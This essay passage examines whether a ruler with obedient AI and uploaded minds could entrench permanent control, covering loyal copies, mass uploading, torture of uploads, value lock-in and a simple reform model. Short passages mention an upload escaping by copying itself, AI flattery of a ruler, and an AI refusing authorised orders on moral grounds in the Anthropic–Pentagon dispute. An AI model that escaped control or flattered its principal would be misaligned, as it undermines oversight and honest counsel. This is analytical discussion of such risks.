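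Robin Hanson, an economist who has written about uploads since the 1990s, is sceptical. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy run by "ems", his word for emulated people, most of them copies of about a thousand very productive humans. They compete, trade and form clans with their own copies, and no single mind rules them. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, he argues that large organisations have always struggled to maintain shared values. Evolution has already made people about as loyal to their teams as it easily could, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. Short-lived copies of a single mind would also learn less than copies that each adapted to a different job. He thinks property rights and contracts could achieve most of what Shulman wants from shared values, especially if each copy agreed to the terms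 of its life before it existed.

Hanson's objection is strongest where organisations compete, because an army of slow-witted clones would lose. It applies less to a ruler with no competitors, who could tolerate dull officials for ever as long as they were loyal.

A ruler guarded by copies of one uploaded person could find that all his guards are disloyal at once. Suppose he has 1,000 guards and each has a 1% chance of being secretly disloyal. If they are different people, about ten will be disloyal and the other 990 can stop them. If they are copies of one person, there is a 99% chance that all are loyal and a 1% chance that none are. Replacing them with fresh copies every morning would not help, because the saved original would be disloyal too. He would do better with copies of several people who disliked one another, much as past dictators balanced one security service against another.

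A ruler with obedient AI might not need loyal copies of uploaded minds, because the AI can do the same work without a human's pride or homesickness. The copies would be most useful to a ruler who did not trust AI, since people have long experience of what other people want and how they betray each other.

Uploaded copies would also affect a ruler's relations with other states. In one of Shulman's examples, a country could destroy its enemy with a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants when the enemy struck back. Ordinary people would refuse to attack, but a superorganism might see the loss as routine, since it could replace the lost copies after building new computers. Neighbours would have good reason to fear such a country. Shulman also suggests that copies loyal to each side could form joint inspection teams and enforce treaties that human inspectors could not. That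 might free rulers from the fear of foreign attack, though in his version the inspectors would watch every citizen in the world.

### Would a ruler upload his subjects?

People with bodies need land, food and clean air, while uploads need only computers and power, and a paused upload needs almost nothing. A ruler who wanted the land but was reluctant to kill could store everyone as paused uploads and tell himself that he might wake them later. If a mind took up a million gigabytes and storage cost $15 per thousand gigabytes, storing one person would cost $15,000 and storing eight billion would cost $120 trillion. That is more than the world produces in a year today, but only about 1% of a year's output in an economy a hundred times as large.

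The scanning method Bostrom describes destroys the brain, so people would resist compulsory scanning about as hard as they would resist extermination, and the ruler would run the same risks. He would have reason to force it on them only if he badly wanted the land but was unwilling to kill anyone outright. Volunteers might be easier to find, particularly among the dying.

Running uploads might not save the ruler much either. A human brain uses about 20 watts, under 1% of the average person's total energy use today. But the eight graphics chips that *AGI and Lock-in* takes as roughly equal to a brain, or better, draw about 3,200 watts, more than that average. Hardware would have to improve a great deal before uploads needed little energy, though the ruler could also reduce their energy use by running them slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, an upload would experience one day in nearly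 three years. Even then, he would save only a tiny share of his output.

Complete oversight is the more striking gain. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how testers could study a person through unlimited copies. They could hold thousands of separate conversations with the copies, in calm and stressful settings, change their brain chemistry, leave some for years in artificial surroundings, and watch for signs of lying throughout. A ruler could stage a rebellion for a subject's copy to find out whether she would join one, without her ever knowing. Frightened people could no longer hide what they thought, and a ruler willing to punish people for what their copies had done could target only the real rebels.

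However, a ruler would have little practical need to know what his uploaded subjects think. An upload cannot physically mix dangerous chemicals, and if he kept his subjects on computers with no connection to anything he depended on, their hatred would not endanger him. If he connected them, one clever upload could escape and copy itself faster than any human conspiracy could recruit. Isolating the computers would protect him better than reading billions of minds, since he could misjudge any one of them. A ruler who isolated them and still read everyone's thoughts, or edited the ones he disliked, would be doing it because he cared what people believed.

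### Company, admiration and cruelty

Once AI does all the work, the remaining reasons for keeping uploads are mostly personal. A ruler who lived for centuries might want friends who remembered the world he came from. He could keep a few hundred of them running and wake others when he missed them. After a quarrel, he could restore a friend to the day before it, so that she would not remember what he had done. Some rulers would enjoy this, but others might feel that they no longer had any real company.

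A ruler who wanted admiration could find one sincere admirer and make a billion copies of that person. This avoids the problem of manufactured love, at least for the original, who came to admire him without being edited. But he might not value a billion copies of one opinion more than the opinion itself. If he wanted many different people to admire him, he would have to either preserve their differences and let them make up their own minds, or edit them and know that their admiration was manufactured.

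Uploading would make cruel rulers far more dangerous. Every tyrant's victims so far have eventually died, but an upload would have no body to wear out and could be restored from a saved copy whenever it was destroyed. It could also run much faster than a living brain. If a ruler kept 10,000 enemies running at 1,000 times normal speed for 1,000 years, they would have ten billion years of experience in total, about as much as everyone now alive has in fifteen months. If he also made a million copies of each, the total would be more than a thousand times the experience of everyone who has ever lived. Habryka thinks hardly anyone would want to make such copies, but a single ruler who did could cause suffering on this scale.

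This assumes that uploads can feel, and philosophers disagree about that. If they cannot, the torture would hurt nobody, but a ruler who uploaded his subjects by force would have killed them, even if he believed they had survived.

The same technology could give people extremely good lives. Uploads would never have to be hungry or ill, and each could have a landscape to live in and centuries to spend with friends. A happy upload would need no more computing power than a miserable one, so a ruler with even a little goodwill towards his subjects could give all of them good lives. He could also let every upload shut itself down for good, which would limit how much anyone had to suffer, but he could later take that option away.

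## Would a ruler's aims last for centuries?

People seldom want the same things at eighty as at twenty, and a ruler who never aged would have far longer to change his mind. He might tire of public displays of loyalty, or lose the religion in whose name he took power. Totalitarian control can last for centuries only if someone keeps wanting it, or if a ruler who wants it now makes that aim impossible to change later. Finnveden and colleagues describe machines that could hold an aim constant almost indefinitely, but a ruler would first have to decide to use them that way.

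### What a ruler would want after long reflection

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that advanced AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. He meant, roughly, what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. "Coherent" refers mainly to combining the wishes of many people, so for a single ruler we need to consider only his own extrapolated values.

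Knowledge alone may not determine what those values are. A commenter on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* gives the example of someone who likes the feeling of heat in his mouth but does not know that warmth and spiciness are different. When he finds out, he could decide that he likes hot drinks, chillies, both or neither. Learning the difference does not determine his choice, which depends on how he wants to resolve such questions.

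Habryka asks us to imagine that Putin has everything he wants, no longer has to worry about keeping control of Russia, and can make himself wiser and learn any fact. He guesses that Putin, like the vast majority of people, would then want a world full of happy and fulfilled beings. Habryka argues that even a brutal leader has friends, people he loves and a sense of beauty much like everyone else's. He thinks a dictator, being human, starts much closer to the rest of us than a dog or a chatbot does. He does not think all intelligent minds discover the same morality. He expects that most animals and AI systems would end up with very alien values if they reflected in this way, and allows that people might end up far apart too.

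Others doubt that all humans would reach similar values after reflection. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who asks whether people are similar enough for this and suggests Stalin as someone who might not be. Althaus is most worried about sadists and fanatics. Some sadists would remove their sadistic urges if they could, but others approve of them and see empathy as weakness. Fanatics regard doubt as evil, so they may refuse to begin the reflection that Habryka is counting on.

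Another commenter objected that nobody has specified the process of extrapolation precisely. If it meant simulating a ruler's thoughts for a very long time, the simulated ruler might go mad, and we would learn little about the original man from his conclusions. Habryka replied that a bad process would be bad for anyone, so it gives no special reason to worry about Putin. That is a fair defence of his comparison between people, but a real ruler would have to reflect while he ruled, so his subjects would still have reason to worry about a bad process.

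### The order in which he learns

In May 2026, a critic answered Habryka in a separate LessWrong post that imagines Hitler gaining perfect knowledge and perfect control over his own mind. Whether he becomes harmless or monstrous might depend on which he gains first. If he gains the knowledge first, he learns that Jews did not cause the troubles he blamed on them, and he drops his hatred in embarrassment. If he gains the control first, he may fear that learning more will make him resemble his enemies. He could then fix Nazi ideals in his mind so firmly that no later discovery would change them.

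One reader replied that making a hatred permanent makes no sense if the hatred was only a means to something else. If Hitler hated Jews because he thought they were ruining Germany, a permanent hatred would bind him even when it harmed Germany. But few people know exactly which of their wishes are means and which are ends. Someone else in the discussion suggested that a Hitler who knew everything might keep his hatred because he enjoyed feeling superior.

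Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's proposal looks for what many possible paths of a person's thinking have in common. This may answer the critic's objection to the proposal, but a living ruler follows only one path. He could still protect himself by asking his AI for advice before he altered his mind, and Herd thinks he surely would. The advice would help only if he wanted to avoid the mistake. Kaj Sotala's obsessive hater, who wants Bob to suffer as much as possible, would see that further reflection might lead him to let Bob go, so he would arrange his reflection to prevent that.

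Ruthenis's zealot, who still wants sinners in hell after he stops believing in God, might find a new justification for punishing them. Another commenter on Habryka's post argued that a man with such power would be the nearest thing to a god, and could conclude that punishing sinners was now his job.

The May critic also expects some rulers to reach disastrous conclusions without malice. One might decide that death gives life its meaning and decree that everyone must die on schedule. Another might decide that intelligence makes people unhappy and forbid anyone to be cleverer than average. Enforcing either decree would take lasting and very intrusive control. A third ruler might decide that humanity should make way for nature, which would soon lead to human extinction rather than lasting control.

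### Does secure power improve people?

Herd argues that power has corrupted people mainly because they had to compete for it and could lose it, often along with their lives. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals, nothing to fear, an honest adviser, and centuries to think. Herd believes that people change more than we usually think, and that happy people hardly ever abuse those in their power. An unhappy ruler could ask his AI how to become happy. His critics could still call him a tyrant and a fool, and Herd expects him to ask the AI whether they had a point. After enough advice and reflection, Herd thinks, most rulers would let other people live well and freely, while keeping a great deal for their own projects.

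Herd sums this up by saying that secure power "purifies", meaning that it makes a ruler's beliefs and values more consistent with one another. A ruler would become better or worse depending on whether, on balance, he wishes others well or harm. In a later reply to a reader, Herd said he did not expect anyone's values to change, and was counting on ordinary human values to produce good results when a ruler had great power and intelligence. If that is his view, much more depends on who the ruler is at the start.

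Some evidence suggests that people underestimate how much they will change. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported surveys of more than 19,000 adults. People of all ages said their personalities, values and tastes had changed a good deal over the past ten years, but they expected much less change in the next ten. This supports Herd, though the oldest people surveyed were only 68 and older people reported less change than younger ones. The same mistake could be dangerous in a ruler, who might see no harm in fixing his aims if he wrongly believed he had finished changing.

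A reader of Herd's debate with cousin_it replied that comfort makes people complacent. People often rethink their lives because something has gone wrong and they can no longer distract themselves from it. A ruler with superintelligent AI would never run out of distractions. The reader compared him to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never faces a difficulty unless he requests one. We would not expect that child to grow into a good man, even after centuries. The comparison is a little unfair to adults, who have already had some difficulties to learn from, but it shows that a person may learn nothing just by living longer.

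The same reader doubts that a ruler who did seek wisdom would reach Herd's tolerant conclusions. His AI could truthfully tell him that he would be happier as a Confucian, a Christian or a Scientologist, so whoever designed the AI would greatly influence what he came to believe.

A ruler's old habits could also outlast the dangers that produced them. A commenter on Habryka's post argues that Stalin's paranoia was how he prevented a palace coup, and that it was inseparable from the skill that kept him in power. Such a man might feel lost if he no longer needed to watch his subordinates, or he might keep seeing plots, as Stalin did while his real rivals were disappearing. Herd could answer that even forty years of fear would fade over a thousand years of safety. But nobody has lived long enough to test this, and a frightened ruler might do something irreversible in the first decade.

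### Would he want honest advice?

Herd's case depends on the ruler hearing the truth. cousin_it expects him to ask his AI for flattery instead, and thinks that hearing only agreement would gradually make him see other people as less important, or even less real. A commenter on Habryka's post similarly suggests that narcissists, who find reflection painful, might use their power to get ever more extravagant praise while believing that they were growing wiser.

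As evidence that rulers want a yes-man, cousin_it says the US government demanded that Claude, the AI made by Anthropic, "not restrict them in any way". News reports support only part of this. According to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was labelling Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain.

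The courts have since disagreed about the label. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case about a separate designation under another law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised.

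The Pentagon wanted AI that would not refuse orders, but none of these reports describes a demand for flattery. An AI could carry out every order and still say plainly that some were foolish, so the dispute is weak evidence that rulers would reject honest advice. It better supports another of cousin_it's claims, that a ruler would not accept an AI able to stop him on moral grounds. The Pentagon did accept the limits of the law, and a court could rule against it. "All lawful uses" would not limit a ruler who wrote the laws himself.

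### Reform or permanence

A simple model shows how much time helps. Suppose that each year a cruel ruler has a chance *a* of a lasting change for the better and a chance *b* of fixing his present aims for good. Otherwise he carries on as before. He might fix his aims in the first year, or do neither in the first year and fix them in the second, and so on. Adding up these chances gives

*b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)²*b* + … = *b*/(*a* + *b*).

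If *a* is 1% and *b* is 3%, he has a 75% chance of ending up with his cruel aims fixed.

| Yearly chance of reform, *a* | Yearly chance of fixing, *b* | Chance he ends up fixed | Average wait | Chance of neither within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 75% | 25 years | 2% |
| 3% | 1% | 25% | 25 years | 2% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9% | 91 years | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 500 years | 82% |

In the first row, the matter is almost certain to be settled within a century, so the other nine centuries of a thousand-year reign would make little difference. Dividing both chances by ten would make the wait ten times as long but leave the odds at 75%. However long he rules, reform is the more likely outcome only if *a* is greater than *b*.

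Nobody knows what *a* and *b* would be. Herd in effect expects *a* to be much larger than *b*, because a secure ruler keeps learning and has little reason to restrict his future choices. The reader who warned of complacency expects *a* to be small, and adds that a ruler might alter his mind so that he never wants to reflect again. That case would count toward *b* even if he had not meant to make anything permanent.

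A delay could make a ruler much less likely to end up with fixed aims. Suppose he has to confirm twice that he wants to fix them, each time after a long pause and with an even chance of changing his mind. Only a quarter of his attempts would then succeed, so *b* would fall from 3% to about 0.75%, and his chance of ending up with fixed aims would fall from 75% to about 43%. But a ruler with absolute power could abolish the delay whenever he felt sure of himself, unless his machines prevented him.

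The model also assumes that reform is permanent, but real people relapse. Imagine a ruler who swings between tolerance and zeal, spends two-thirds of his time tolerant, and will one day make whichever outlook he then has permanent. If he were equally likely to do this in either state, there would be a two-thirds chance that he ended up permanently tolerant. But zealots have more reason to make their views permanent. If he were five times as likely to do so in a given year of zeal as in a year of tolerance, the chance of permanent zeal would be about 71%, provided his outlook changed much more often than he was tempted to make it permanent.

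### Why a ruler might bind himself, or refuse to

Faith gives a ruler a reason to keep his aims from changing. A believer may think that losing his faith is the worst thing that could happen to him, so he would want to prevent it even if his future self would not mind. In the discussion of his post, Althaus quotes Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky expects that some people will build AI to help them promote their religion, "not to help me question it". *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want power without serving any sacred cause and would in principle remain open to reflection and compromise. On this view, the rulers whose aims are most dangerous to everyone else are also the most likely to keep those aims from changing.

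Kind rulers may also fear what they could become. In a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, someone offers Gandhi a large sum to take a pill that makes him slightly less opposed to murder. He could do a lot of good with the money, so he accepts. After enough of these pills, he is willing to kill and no longer sees anything wrong with it. A participant in the debate over the May post said he would want protection against this kind of change. If his future self ever filled the universe with torture chambers, he would want his mind reset to its present state so he could work out what had gone wrong.

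Such protection need not rule out improvement. Herd suggests that a ruler could try each major change for a while, return to his earlier state, and then use a record of the trial to decide whether to adopt it. Short trials would catch changes that quickly went wrong, but they would miss damage that built up over thousands of small steps. To catch that, he could keep a copy of his original self with the power to veto later changes. This would make him safer if the original was decent, but a bigot's copy would veto the changes his subjects needed.

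Distrust of their heirs gives mortal rulers another reason to fix their aims in place. The Hongwu Emperor, who founded China's Ming dynasty, abolished the office of chancellor in 1380 after accusing the chancellor of plotting against him. He ordered his descendants never to restore it and prescribed death for anyone who proposed doing so. When he died in 1398, the throne went to his chosen heir, a grandson, but one of the emperor's sons seized it four years later. Later emperors never formally restored the office, though their grand secretaries gradually took over much of its work. The ban lasted more than two centuries, but the emperor could not make his successors keep to its purpose. Obedient AI that knew what he had wanted might have held them to it after his death.

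Herd thinks a secure ruler would usually refuse to bind himself, because he would give up freedom for no benefit when he could simply order whatever he wants next century. This is convincing for a ruler who mainly wants to get his way, but less so for one who cares now about what happens later, since he may not trust his future self. Habryka likewise thinks a ruler would have to work hard to stay the same for thousands of years. A commenter replied that a ruler could become far more intelligent without ever questioning his values, and might make them permanent because those values recommend it.

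A ruler could bind his successors without restricting himself. He could change his mind until he died and have his machines enforce his final wishes afterward. Herd's objection would not apply, so a ruler who expected to die may be more likely to leave behind a permanent regime than one who expected to live forever. The regime would preserve whatever he wanted at the end of his life, which might be his wisest view or one he adopted out of fear in old age.

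### Can a fixed programme of control keep working?

Even if a ruler's aims never changed, the people he controlled would. In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, an evolutionary psychologist argues that no species that reproduces could stay in the same oppressed condition for thousands of generations. Any inherited trait that helped people have more children under the regime would spread, including traits that did so by helping them evade it. Predators and prey adapt to each other in this way, as do parasites and their hosts. A regime that could not adapt to new ways of evading it would struggle to keep control.

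The ruling family would change too. Suppose a founder is three standard deviations above average in his desire to dominate, and inherited genes account for 40% of the variation in that trait. If he and his descendants married people of average desire, and upbringing made no difference, his children would average 0.6 standard deviations above the mean and his grandchildren 0.3. A strict upbringing might keep his descendants closer to him, but he could not rely on genes to preserve his character.

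Biological evolution would matter little over a few centuries, because even a thousand years is only about 33 generations. People learn much faster than they evolve. They can invent slang that censors do not recognise, or find out which behaviour the police ignore, and pass this on within days. The objection is therefore stronger if it includes what people teach one another as well as what they inherit.

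The psychologist poses a dilemma for a ruler whose regime is run by AI. If the AI has fixed goals, its subjects will eventually find its weaknesses, but if it can change its goals to keep up with them, the regime is no longer permanent. However, an AI can keep its goal and change its methods, as a chess program does when it answers a new opening with new moves while still trying to win. A ruler could likewise fix the aim of preventing all dissent and let the AI revise how it does so. The dilemma has more force against a ruler who also fixes the methods, for instance by making a particular set of rituals and informers sacred.

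In the discussion that followed, another participant suggested several ways for a regime to keep control. It could engineer people to be docile, decide who had children, read its subjects' minds or serve a single dictator who never aged. Controlling births would make evolution work in the ruler's favor, though slowly. The participant also pointed out that animals' bodies have kept their own cells in check for hundreds of millions of years, even though any cell may become cancerous. This comparison supports the possibility of lasting control only up to a point, since cancer still kills many animals. Their species survive because new bodies replace the dead ones, whereas a single world regime might have no replacement.

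Farm animals are a closer parallel. People have controlled their movements, breeding and deaths for thousands of years, and the animals have become more docile. The psychologist replied that this control may not last either. Once people can grow meat more cheaply without animals, they will have no reason to keep them, and a ruler who kept people for their labour would likewise replace them once something else could do the work more cheaply. A ruler who wanted people's obedience would still keep them, much as someone who loves hunting would not accept meat grown in a vat.
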